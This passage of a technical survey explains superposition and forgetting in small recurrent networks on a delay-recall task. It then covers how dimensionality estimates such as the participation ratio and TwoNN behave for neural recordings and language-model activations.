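In the k-delay task, the network receives one number at each step and must output the number it received k steps earlier. With k = 2, the inputs 5, 2, 7, 0, 0 should produce the outputs 0, 0, 5, 2, 7. At each step, the network has to hold k + 1 numbers: the one due now and the k due later.

The simplest version is linear:

hₜ = W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ, with output w_y · hₜ

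The state starts at zero, so h₁ = W_x x₁ and h₂ = W_x x₂ + W_h W_x x₁. Each further step multiplies everything already in the state by W_h again, which gives

hₜ = Σₛ W_hˢ W_x xₜ₋ₛ

where s is the age of an input and runs from 0 to t − 1. If wₛ stands for W_hˢ W_x, the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by the direction for its age. This is a linear representation like those in the first section, except that the features are "the input now", "the input one step ago" and so on. A single input moves from w₀ to w₁ to w₂ as it gets older.

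*The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, points out that a recurrent network gains a feature at every step, so it eventually has to forget some features or superpose them. A feedforward network has a fixed number of features, so a wide enough one could give each its own axis. With k + 1 units, a recurrent network can solve the delay task perfectly by passing each number from one unit to the next and dropping it after the last. Most of the experiments used two units and delays of two to seven steps, which rules this solution out.

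### Two kinds of interference

A made-up network with two units and a delay of 2 shows what can go wrong. Let W_h turn the state (u, v) into ((u − v)/2, (u + v)/2), which rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 29%. A new input of 1 adds (1, 0). The directions for ages 0 to 4 are then

(1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0.25), (−0.25, 0)

The readout is twice the second coordinate, so it gives exactly 1 for an input of 1 that is two steps old.

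Suppose an input of 1 is followed only by zeros. The outputs should be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, but they are 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0. The input also appears one step early at full strength and one step late at half strength. Sharma and colleagues call this projection interference. Even with only one active input, it occurs whenever the direction for a wrong age is not perpendicular to the readout.

Composition interference requires at least two active inputs whose directions add up to the direction of another input. An input of 1 from two steps ago and an input of 0.5 now give the state (0, 0.5) + (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 0.5). A single input of 1 from one step ago gives the same state. If all later inputs are zero, the correct outputs from this step on are 1, 0, 0.5 for the first history and 0, 1, 0 for the second, but the network outputs 1, 1, 0.5 for both. A different readout could remove the early copy in the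 previous example, but no readout can separate these two histories, because they lead to the same state.

### Four terms in the loss

Sharma and colleagues worked out how these errors enter the training loss of a linear network. They assume that each input is nonzero with probability p, independently of all the others, and that the nonzero values have mean μ and mean square ν. (The paper's main text calls ν the variance, but its derivation uses the mean square.) Let aₛ = w_y · wₛ be the readout of an input of 1 at age s. The error at one step is xₜ₋ₖ − Σₛ aₛxₜ₋ₛ. When this is squared and averaged, the square of an input contributes pν and the product of two different inputs contributes p²μ². After the first k steps, the expected loss per step is therefore

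pν(aₖ − 1)² + pν Σₛ≠ₖ aₛ² − 2p²μ² Σₛ≠ₖ aₛ + p²μ² Σₛ≠ₛ′ aₛaₛ′

The first term is the task error, which is zero when the input that is due has a readout of exactly 1. The second is the penalty for projection interference, which is lowest when the directions for all other ages are short or perpendicular to the readout.

The third term, the mean correction, lowers the loss when inputs of the wrong age have positive readouts. Leaking these inputs into the output helps because the network has no bias term, and so no other way to add something close to the average input. Sharma's thesis shows that a network with an output bias can use the bias instead, and that with the best bias the last two terms disappear for very long sequences.

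The fourth term, composition interference, falls when pairs of ages have readouts of opposite sign, so it favours directions that point opposite ways. It measures only the average effect of overlapping inputs, so it vanishes if the inputs have a mean of zero. The two histories above still lead to the same state in that case, and the error from confusing them is then part of the first two terms.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and ν is 1/3, so p²μ² is 0.75p times pν. If 1% of inputs are nonzero, the last two terms hardly matter.

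### Smooth forgetting in linear networks

Sharma and colleagues trained a linear network with two units on the 3-delay task, with 10% of inputs nonzero. Early in training, the directions for inputs of all ages lined up with the readout, so the network responded to recent inputs without separating them by age. The directions then fanned out in order of age. In the final network, each step rotated an input by about 30 degrees and shrank it by a constant factor, so the directions spiraled toward the origin. They call this smooth forgetting because an old input fades gradually and never quite disappears.

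The shrinking is necessary. Sharma and colleagues prove that if W_h has an eigenvalue of size 1 or more, the loss grows without limit on long sequences unless the weights satisfy an exact condition that training would practically never meet. In this task an input should stop affecting the output after k steps, whereas in the sentiment classifiers a word at the start of a review should still affect the output at the end.

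The evidence that rotation is best is empirical. The researchers trained a two-unit network at each point on a fine grid of values for the trace and determinant of W_h, which determine whether the network spirals, and held both fixed during training. For delays of 2 and 4 at three levels of sparsity, the best network always spiraled inward.

The angle of 30 degrees is harder to explain, because the four relevant ages in the 3-delay task could sit 90 degrees apart and overlap less. The search on the 2-delay task suggests that the mean correction is largely responsible, because small angles let several ages have positive readouts. With 30% of inputs nonzero, the best network's loss consisted of 0.54 for task error, 0.48 for projection interference, −0.35 for mean correction and 0.13 for composition interference, so the mean correction offset much of the projection interference. Small angles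 were favored less as inputs became sparser.

### Half the space without interference

Adding a ReLU to the output changes which arrangement is best. The inputs must now be zero or positive. If they are also rare enough that only one affects the state at a time, the loss per step is approximately

pν[(ReLU(aₖ) − 1)² + Σₛ≠ₖ ReLU(aₛ)²]

Because of the ReLU, directions with a negative readout no longer interfere with the output. The best plan is to keep inputs in these directions, on the side of the state space that faces away from the readout, until they are due. Driscoll and colleagues' network also kept its memory ring in directions that did not affect the output. In a plane, the directions that do not affect a linear readout form a single line, and the ReLU extends them to half of the plane.

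Flipping the sign of W_h in the made-up network shows the benefit. The directions for ages 0 to 5 become

(1, 0), (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5), (0.25, −0.25), (−0.25, 0), (0.125, 0.125)

A single input of 1 gives readouts of 0, −1, 1, −0.5, 0, 0.25, which the ReLU turns into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.25. This removes the early copy and leaves only faint late ones. The squared error from this input, summed over all steps, is about 0.08, compared with about 1.26 for the original network with the same ReLU.

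The flipped network does badly when inputs come close together. If two inputs of 1 arrive in a row, the readout when the first is due is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is zero. Sharma and colleagues suspect that such cancellation is why networks trained on dense inputs do not use the free half of the plane.

The original network rotates an input by 90 degrees between its arrival and the time the network must output it, and the flipped one rotates it by 270 degrees. For the 7-delay task, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output at each of 200 levels of input sparsity, and measured the 50 best at each level. As inputs became sparser, the angle in these networks jumped from about 90 to about 270 degrees, and inputs began to fade faster.

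The jump came at different points for different delays. With 30% of inputs nonzero, the best networks for delays of 2 and 3 had reached about 270 degrees, while the best one for a delay of 7 was at 107. The upper figure is approximate, since the best 5-delay networks settled near 230 degrees at the highest sparsity. Sharma's thesis also describes an unstable range at intermediate sparsity, where one 5-delay network rotated its inputs by 797 degrees, more than two full turns. If larger networks also have such a range, the sparsity of the data would not be enough to predict the arrangement.

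The approximate loss depends heavily on inputs being rare. In the made-up network, an input takes 14 steps to shrink below 1% of its original size. Two or more of the last 14 inputs are nonzero less than 1% of the time if 1% of inputs are nonzero, but 95% of the time if 30% are.

### Sharp forgetting

With linear recurrence, the directions have to follow a spiral, so at longer delays some of them inevitably fall outside the free half. The networks put the newest inputs inside it, because those have the longest directions. A ReLU in the recurrence removes this restriction:

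hₜ = W_x xₜ + W_h ReLU(hₜ₋₁)

Another made-up network with two units solves the 2-delay task exactly for a single input, holding it at three ages without interference. A new input of 1 adds (1, 0) to the state. At each step, the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then W_h turns (u, v) into (−v, u − v). The state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) to (−1, −1), and then to (0, 0) because the ReLU removes both negative coordinates. If the readout is −0.5 times the sum of the coordinates, its values are −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0. Setting the negative values to zero gives outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

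Sharma and colleagues call this sharp forgetting. It works only for isolated inputs. If two inputs of 1 arrive in a row, the state goes through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0), and the outputs are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0. The first input comes out at half strength and the second is lost.

In the sparsest of the main experiments, the best trained networks kept all the waiting inputs in the free half and only the due input outside it. They forgot sharply at short delays, but two units were not flexible enough to do this at long delays.

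These were the best of 100 networks for each setting, and most networks did not turn out this way. In a separate check, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each kind at several delays and sparsities and counted those that met loose criteria for the expected arrangement. Shi and colleagues put the share that met the criteria at roughly 8% to 54%. For networks with a ReLU in the recurrence, the range was 8% to 31%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of training networks with only two units. The theory predicts the best solution much better than the result of a typical training run.

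### Several features at once

Sharma and colleagues also gave two-unit networks five numbers per step instead of one, each with a slightly different importance, and required them to output all five after the delay. With no delay, the best network kept all five in the pentagon from the first section. The best network kept three at a delay of 1, two at a delay of 2, and one at delays of 3 and 5.

Each feature that a network keeps needs one direction for each of k + 1 ages, so these networks held 5, 6, 6, 4 and 6 directions respectively. Keeping all five features at a delay of 5 would have taken 30 directions. A network keeps a feature for the whole delay or not at all, because remembering it for only part of the delay does not help the output. The networks usually kept the most important feature, but the importances were close enough that they sometimes kept another instead.

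Sharma's thesis proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that holding inputs of different ages may be easier than holding several features. The proposed reason is that each feature needs its own readout, which can pick up interference from everything else in the state, while a waiting input needs no readout until it is due.

Results from larger networks partly supported the theory. With ten features and a delay of 2, a network with ten units represented all 30 combinations of feature and age with almost no interference. The largest test used 100 units, 75 features and a delay of 2, which makes 225 combinations. In all 1,000 trained networks, the average readout of features at the wrong age was negative, as the theory predicts. The networks with the lowest loss also had positive average readouts for the features that were due.

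It is hard to judge from these averages how well the networks remembered. Perfect recall of every feature would give an average of 1 for the due features, but in the plotted results it stays below 0.1. A delay line built by hand from 100 units could recall 33 of the 75 features perfectly, for an average of 0.44. The trained networks therefore probably kept a few features and dropped most of the rest. In some networks the average for due features was negative. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the ReLU blocked the training signal, since this did not happen with a leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative value.

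### What PCA and TDR would show

The made-up networks are simple enough that we can calculate what an analyst would find. With independent inputs, the covariance of the states is the variance of the inputs times Σₛ wₛwₛᵀ. For the first network, this sum is a matrix with diagonal entries 1.4 and 0.6 and off-diagonal entries 0.2. PCA gives two components with 72% and 28% of the variance. The leading component points about 13 degrees away from the first axis, so it matches none of the ages' directions, which all lie at multiples of 45 degrees.

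The network with the flipped W_h has exactly the same covariance. Flipping the sign only reverses the directions for odd ages, and wₛwₛᵀ is the same for wₛ and −wₛ. PCA therefore can't distinguish a network that uses the free half of the plane from one that doesn't.

If the analyst lists only the current input as a task variable for TDR, the regression finds w₀ and treats everything older as noise. If the list includes the last three inputs, the regression finds all three directions correctly, because the inputs are independent. But TDR then makes the directions perpendicular. If it takes them from newest to oldest, w₀ stays at (1, 0), w₁ becomes (0, 0.5), and w₂ becomes zero, so TDR would show no direction for the one input that should determine the output.

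The best linear decoder explains 75% of the variance of the newest input, 50% of the one before it and 44% of the one that is due. Over inputs of all ages, these shares add up to 2, the number of units, which Jaeger showed to be the maximum for a linear network. The flipped network has the same scores, but its ReLU output explains about 92% of the variance of the due input when inputs are rare, so the linear score of 44% greatly understates what the network remembers.

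The fixed-point method finds a single fixed point at the origin in both networks. Its eigenvalues, 0.5 ± 0.5i for the first network and −0.5 ± 0.5i for the flipped one, give the correct rotation and decay.

A linear description would mislead an analyst about the network that forgets sharply. Its W_h has eigenvalues of size 1, so a linear description with both units active predicts that an input circulates forever, but the input is gone after three steps. The fixed point at the origin lies exactly where both ReLUs switch on and off, so no single matrix describes the motion around it.

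In a network this small, an analyst can measure every wₛ by sending in one pulse and recording the state at each step. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a more general algorithm, which finds a basis that shows where a trained network stores each variable over time. If a network had thousands of features and no list of them existed, an analyst would not know which pulses to send. A sparse dictionary would not need pulses, but it might need a separate entry for each feature at each number of steps since the feature appeared in the input.

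### Independent inputs, pure recall and few units

Sharma and colleagues assume that inputs are independent over time, which words in a text are not. The assumption is common. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the delay-task paper, note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has used sparse, uncorrelated features. Correlated inputs would add terms to the loss. The theory also assumes that nonzero inputs are rare. Sharma's thesis calls this very reasonable, since most features are absent from most tokens, but the later paper acknowledges that it may be a strong assumption for some tasks.

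The task requires only recall, so the network never has to combine inputs or let one input change its response to another, as the sentiment networks did with "not". The delay is also fixed, which seems to matter for the spiral. When Sharma and colleagues drew the delay at random from 0 to 10 steps and used a cue to signal when to respond, many two-unit networks placed the ages of each feature along a shrinking line instead of a spiral. They call these results preliminary because two units are too few to do that task perfectly.

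Rotation alone isn't evidence that a network has too little room for what it must remember. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) optimised networks for memory that resists noise and uses little energy, and these networks also had rotational dynamics (*Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*). The networks also matched some features of prefrontal recordings better, although the journal's assessment called the evidence incomplete.

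Nearly all the detailed results come from networks with two units, and the 100-unit test measured only averages. Sharma and colleagues expect recurrence to make superposition worse in large models, because a fixed-size state has less room for each input when the network must remember more of them. They consider this less of a problem for transformers, which can use attention to access earlier tokens instead of carrying everything in one state.

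## How many dimensions the activity fills

A network with two units can fill at most two dimensions, however many past inputs it stores. For larger networks the number has to be measured. Researchers who study recurrent networks and those who study language models both report that it is small, but they often measure different things. The review *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) distinguishes embedding dimension, which is roughly the number of perpendicular axes needed to contain the activity, from intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. A circle on a sheet of paper has an embedding dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one.

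### Participation ratio and TwoNN

The participation ratio measures embedding dimension. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

When D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is D. A weak extra component hardly changes it. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, although the states span three dimensions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the ratio a soft count of eigenvalues and note that that many of the largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

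About 90% of the sentiment LSTM's variance lies in two or three components, so its participation ratio must be below 4. The ratio would be highest if three components each held 30% of the variance and the rest were spread very thinly, which gives 1/(3 × 0.3²), or about 3.7.

TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") estimates intrinsic dimension from distances. For each state, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows as rᵈ. If the states are evenly dense near the chosen one, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is x⁻ᵈ. This means that μ exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ, and the average of ln μ is 1/d. With n states, the estimate is

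d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% further away, and in 1,000 dimensions about 0.07%, so estimates of high dimensions depend on tiny differences in distance.

A curved set can score high on the participation ratio and low on TwoNN. Suppose the activity depends on one angle θ through 100 units:

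(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ)

If all angles are equally common, the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 100. But the states form a single closed curve, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1 if the sample is dense enough. With only 100 randomly chosen angles, many neighbouring states would be too far apart to reveal the curve.

Sparse activity can have the same effect. If a network has 1,000 perpendicular features and exactly one is active at a time, with a strength between 1 and 2, the states lie on 1,000 separate line segments. The participation ratio is about 1,000, but one number locates a state on its segment. When 50 of 10,000 features are active, 50 numbers describe their strengths. But TwoNN won't necessarily return 50, because two sampled states almost never have the same 50 features active, so the distance between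 them depends mostly on which features differ.

The scores can also differ in the other direction. If one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others each have a variance of 0.01, the participation ratio is 1.02, but describing the states exactly requires 100 coordinates.

### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

To see what superposition does to the participation ratio, take F = 10,000 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, on random unit directions wᵢ in m = 1,000 dimensions. The covariance matrix is C = Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ. Its eigenvalues add up to its trace, which is 10,000 because every wᵢ has length 1. Their squares add up to the trace of C²:

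Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The 10,000 terms with i = j each equal 1. The other 99,990,000 terms average 1/1,000, the same mean squared overlap that produced the interference noise in the section on unlisted variables. The total is about 10,000 + 99,990 = 109,990, so

PR ≈ 10,000² / 109,990 ≈ 909

For large F and m, this is the same as 1/PR ≈ 1/m + 1/F.

The average eigenvalue is 10, but random overlaps make some larger than others. The largest is near (√10,000 + √1,000)²/1,000, or 17.3, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory. A three-dimensional plot of the top three components would therefore show about 52 of the 10,000 units of variance, or 0.5%. Reaching 90% would take more than 500 components.

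The participation ratio doesn't measure the number of features either. About 909 equally strong features on perpendicular axes would give the same value, and a million features in random directions would give 999. The ratio can't exceed 1,000, the number of dimensions.

This calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and point in random directions, and that the covariance is known exactly. Sparsity affects the result only through the variance, so a rarely active feature counts as much as an always active one with the same variance. Correlations can lower the result considerably. If the 10,000 features came in 100 equal groups whose members always rose and fell together, there would be only 100 independent directions, and the participation ratio would be about 91.

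Unequal variances also lower it. If feature i has variance vᵢ, the formula still works approximately when F is replaced by

F_eff = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²

which is the participation ratio of the feature variances themselves. Suppose the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000. Then F_eff is about 58, the participation ratio is about 55, and the top three components hold about 19% of the variance. The network still has 10,000 features.

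A single dominant feature has an even larger effect. Raising one variance from 1 to 10,000 while leaving the other 9,999 at 1 lowers the participation ratio to about 4. This could happen in a real model, since Shi and colleagues describe one with a single high-variance direction. A low participation ratio is therefore weak evidence that a network has few features.

### What a simple task allows

Recordings may also be low-dimensional because the experiment was simple. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, list more than twenty results in which 1 to 12 dimensions captured much of the variance of 20 to 993 recorded units. They argue that the task limits how many dimensions can appear.

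When a monkey reaches in different directions, two parameters, the angle of the reach and the time since it began, describe the average reach. Together they form the surface of a cylinder. If neural activity changes smoothly, similar angles and times produce similar activity patterns, so only a limited number of clearly different patterns can fit on the surface. Gao and Ganguli define neuronal task complexity as the size of this surface, measured in units of the distance over which activity stays correlated. They prove that the dimension of the trial-averaged data can't exceed this complexity.

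If activity stays similar over 90 degrees of reach direction and 200 milliseconds, then a task with all 360 degrees and reaches of 600 milliseconds allows roughly 4 × 3 = 12 distinct patterns, ignoring constant factors. Recording another thousand neurons would not raise this limit. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported this explanation. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) presents the theory with tests on reaching monkeys. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, now describes low dimensionality as probably expected because typical laboratory tasks are so constrained.

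The limit depends on the network as well as the task. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli attributes dimensionality to both the task's complexity and how the brain encodes the task. The 100-unit curve above has only one task parameter, but its activity changes so quickly with θ that it fills 100 dimensions.

Outside a tightly controlled task, the dimensionality of neural activity may have no such low limit. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues found that dimensionality across the cortex kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. This is compatible with Gao and Ganguli's result, which concerns activity averaged over repeated trials of a task.

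Simple prompts can also limit the dimensionality that an auditor measures in a language model. A set of 200 prompts gives 200 final-token vectors, which span at most 199 dimensions once their mean is subtracted. If the prompts differ only in the name of a country, the activity may fill far fewer. A feature that none of the prompts activates has no variance, so no measure of dimension can detect it. Low dimensionality on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents when it reads other text.

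Gao and Ganguli's limit is hard to calculate for prompts because text has no obvious parameter that varies smoothly, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But there is some evidence that simpler inputs produce lower estimates. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied TwoNN to final-token vectors from six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Estimates were highest for 100-word passages of general text, followed by 18-word sentences with four clauses, and were lower for two sets of shorter sentences, averaging 8 and 13 words. The datasets also differed in variety and number of examples, so length may not be the only cause.

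Sentence structure affected the estimates too. Baroni and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined their clauses. The versions with "that", which nest one clause inside another, had higher estimates in the later layers.

### Curved sets of states in recurrent networks

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) proves a related limit on the intrinsic dimension of recurrent networks' activity. If the possible inputs form an m-dimensional set, the states the network can visit form a set of at most m + 1 dimensions. The network always starts from the same state, so its current state depends only on the input and the time elapsed, which adds the extra dimension.

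"Input" here means the whole signal over a trial. A constant input (cos θ, sin θ) contains two numbers at each moment, but m is 1 because θ determines the whole signal. A Morse code signal contains only one number at each moment, but m is infinite because the signal can continue in any way. Pellegrino and Chadwick give m = 2 for typical working-memory and decision tasks, 1 for timing tasks and infinity for navigation. They hold the noise fixed to one random sequence. If the noise changed on every trial, it would count as another input and could raise the limit enormously.

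The weights limit the embedding dimension instead. If the recurrent weight matrix is a sum of r rank-one terms, as in Zhang and colleagues' networks, and the network has d input channels, the state stays mostly within r + d dimensions. A designer could therefore choose the two kinds of dimension largely independently.

One of their networks received two angles in turn, held them during a delay and then reported them in the same order. During the delay, its states lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one coordinate stands for each angle. The simplest version is

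(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

which has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 4. The trained network's torus was more irregular, and its shape changed during the response. While the network reported the first angle, the torus shrank along the direction for the second, and the pattern then switched. Pellegrino and Chadwick also prove that storing more angles requires a torus with one dimension per angle.

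In a version of Mante and colleagues' context task, the network's states formed a separate three-dimensional set for each context. The irrelevant input initially affected the state about as much as the relevant one, but its effect shrank during the trial. Plotting only the fixed points would miss this change, and counting principal components would not show which input had lost its effect.

The m + 1 limit is useful when the task has a few continuous variables. Ordinary text is more like Morse code because the next token may be almost anything, so a similar argument would not limit a language model's activity to a few dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because it applies only to systems that follow a differential equation.

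### The peak in the middle layers

Most published estimates for language models use TwoNN or a close relative. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. He used the vectors of all tokens in the passages, about 1,800 per layer. The TwoNN estimate peaked in the middle layers at between 19.2 and 22.1, depending on the model, although the vectors had 768 to 2,048 entries. A maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which compares distances to more neighbours, gave peaks between 23.1 and 29.8.

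Mabrok takes this as evidence that the models' states lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. The similar peaks are striking, but they may partly reflect how the estimator behaves with 1,800 points. The models are also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. He says their sizes span two orders of magnitude, but the largest is only about 12 times the size of the smallest.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object to this interpretation. In simulations with known dimensions, TwoNN and the MLE underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Their main argument is that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because nearly every component of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, which can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such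 a map can flatten a surface into a line but can't do the reverse. The estimates do increase across layers, in both image networks and language models, so they can't be tracking the true dimension.

This argument is incomplete for language models, because researchers usually measure the final token's vector, which attention combines with information from earlier tokens. The theorem covers the vectors of all tokens together, so the dimension of the final token's vector could rise without contradicting it. Schulte and Rügamer avoid this problem with another argument. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts, and therefore countably many states, so the exact intrinsic dimension of the set of states is zero. Any positive estimate must describe the states at some larger scale, much as a tangled thread looks like a solid ball from a distance.

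To find out what the estimates do respond to, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the final-token vectors moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which alone raises the estimate. If two neighbours at distances of 1 and 1.1 both move one unit further away, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.1 to 1.05, and the implied dimension rises from about 10 to 20.

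The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread over many components. The logarithm of the participation ratio is a closely related measure of entropy. So TwoNN and the participation ratio may have similar profiles across layers in practice, even though they can differ greatly in theory. This makes it more believable that the middle-layer peak reflects a change in geometry, but it doesn't justify reading the peak's height as a number of variables.

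### Too few samples

The participation ratio has its own problem with small samples. Chun and colleagues show that, when the inputs produce activity of similar overall size and the numbers involved are large,

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the participation ratio with unlimited inputs and neurons. The smallest of the three has the most influence. For a complete artificial network, the 1/Q term drops out because no units are missing. In the example with 10,000 features, the true value of 909 would appear as about 604 with 1,800 independent inputs, and as about 90 with 100 inputs. An auditor with 100 prompts could easily mistake heavy superposition for a moderately low-dimensional code.

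The bias arises because the calculation averages products of activities, and some of those products use the same input or the same neuron twice. Chun and colleagues leave those products out of both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, which removes the bias from each. They tested the corrected measure on the final-token vectors of a Llama 3 model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 10% of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected values were much too low but kept the same overall shape across layers. The corrected values showed more detail. Both measures peaked towards the middle layers, so that peak does not depend on nearest-neighbour estimates.

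Noise can make TwoNN's estimate too high, the opposite of the error that high dimension causes. A little independent noise in every unit moves each state in all directions, and this movement can account for most of the distance to its nearest neighbours. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, noise made TwoNN greatly overestimate the dimension, while a local version of their corrected participation ratio recovered the true value.

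### Neighbours that share a word

Even with plenty of samples, the choice of text can change what the estimate means. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, 2026) took final-token vectors from four-sentence WikiText-103 passages, each cut off at a chosen noun. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of distinct nouns varied from 1 to 10,000 across datasets. They estimated dimension with GRIDE, a relative of TwoNN that compares each point's distances to its (k/2)-th and k-th nearest neighbours, with k from 16 to 512.

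If there are n nouns, each occurs in N/n passages. Vectors for the same noun cluster together, so when k is smaller than N/n, the neighbours can all be occurrences of that noun. The estimate then describes how one word varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. When k/2 is at least N/n, both neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. This is the global regime. The change begins at

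n = N/k

so with k = 128 it begins at about 78 nouns. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it correctly predicted the change in all eight models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The MLE gave the same result on their main model, Qwen3-8B.

Datasets with fewer nouns have higher dimension estimates in the local regime, probably because each noun appears in more contexts. In the global regime, the estimates instead rise with the number of nouns, then level off.

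This can reverse an ordinary comparison. In Qwen3-8B, with k = 128, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 distinct words and the preposition sample only about 43. On average, each noun occurred about four times and each preposition more than 230 times, so the estimates came from different regimes. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

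The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, which suggests it does not depend on how often words repeat. Datasets near the transition also had a sharper peak in the late layers, but Osman and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods switching from one regime to the other. Vectors for the same word cluster less tightly in those layers, particularly when the dataset has many different words. An auditor could mistake this late peak for a stage of processing in the model.

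### Two meanings of "low-dimensional"

In work on recurrent networks, "low-dimensional" usually means a few principal components hold most of the variance during one task. In the language-model studies that use TwoNN, it means the distances between neighbouring states resemble those in a space of perhaps 20 dimensions. Neither claim implies the other. A peak TwoNN estimate of 20 is compatible with a participation ratio in the hundreds and with thousands of features.

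Both literatures show that activity can occupy fewer dimensions than there are units, and that the inputs affect how many. The size of the difference between the networks is less certain. A fair comparison would use the corrected participation ratio on both, with similar numbers of samples, and would vary the range of inputs. Chun and colleagues' test on Llama 3 comes closest, but 483 sentences per language can reveal at most 482 dimensions per language, far fewer than the 4,096 available.

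Until someone makes that comparison, an intrinsic dimension of 20 does not justify keeping 20 principal components. The 100-unit curve, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its first 20 components account for only 20% of the variance.

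## Language models treated as dynamical systems without a dictionary

Some researchers have applied population methods to large language models without a list of variables or a sparse dictionary to supply one. They first have to decide whether to treat layers or tokens as time steps. Neither choice applies one update repeatedly, as a recurrent network does, so fixed points and attractors mean something different in each case.

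### Layer time and token time

When layers are treated as time steps, layer 11 can change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, because their weights differ. The trajectory also ends after a few dozen steps, so the state has no long run in which to settle.

Successive layers may still bring different states closer together even if they share no fixed point, and an "attractor" in layer time can't mean much more than this. Suppose the state is a single number, layer 1 turns x into x/2 + 1, and layer 2 turns x into x/2 + 5. Their fixed points are 2 and 10, so no state is fixed under both. But starting values of 0 and 8 become 1 and 5 after layer 1, then 5.5 and 7.5 after layer 2, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 2.

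Eigenvalues are also less informative across layers, because the effect of a push depends on a product of different matrices instead of on powers of one matrix. Suppose one layer maps (x, y) to (0, 2x) and the next maps (x, y) to (2y, 0). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, so a push would soon vanish in a recurrent network that applied either one repeatedly. Across these two layers, however, a push of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0).

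In token time the weights stay the same, but because of attention the state is the whole context, which grows at every step. The state can reach a fixed point only once the context window is full and old tokens drop out. A window filled with one repeated word is then a fixed point if the model keeps producing that word. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, compare language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of their past. They found that distances between single hidden vectors were noisy and often poorly related to differences in meaning.

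If a program feeds a model's output back in as its next input, the update rule includes both the program and the model. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) makes this point about loops in which the experimenter chooses whether new text replaces the old text or is appended to it. An attractor found in such a loop may disappear under a different update rule, even with the same model.

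### The path through Llama's layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the model's layers as time steps. They ran 1,000 passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through Llama 3.1 8B. For each passage, they recorded the last token's residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 entries. They call the entries units.

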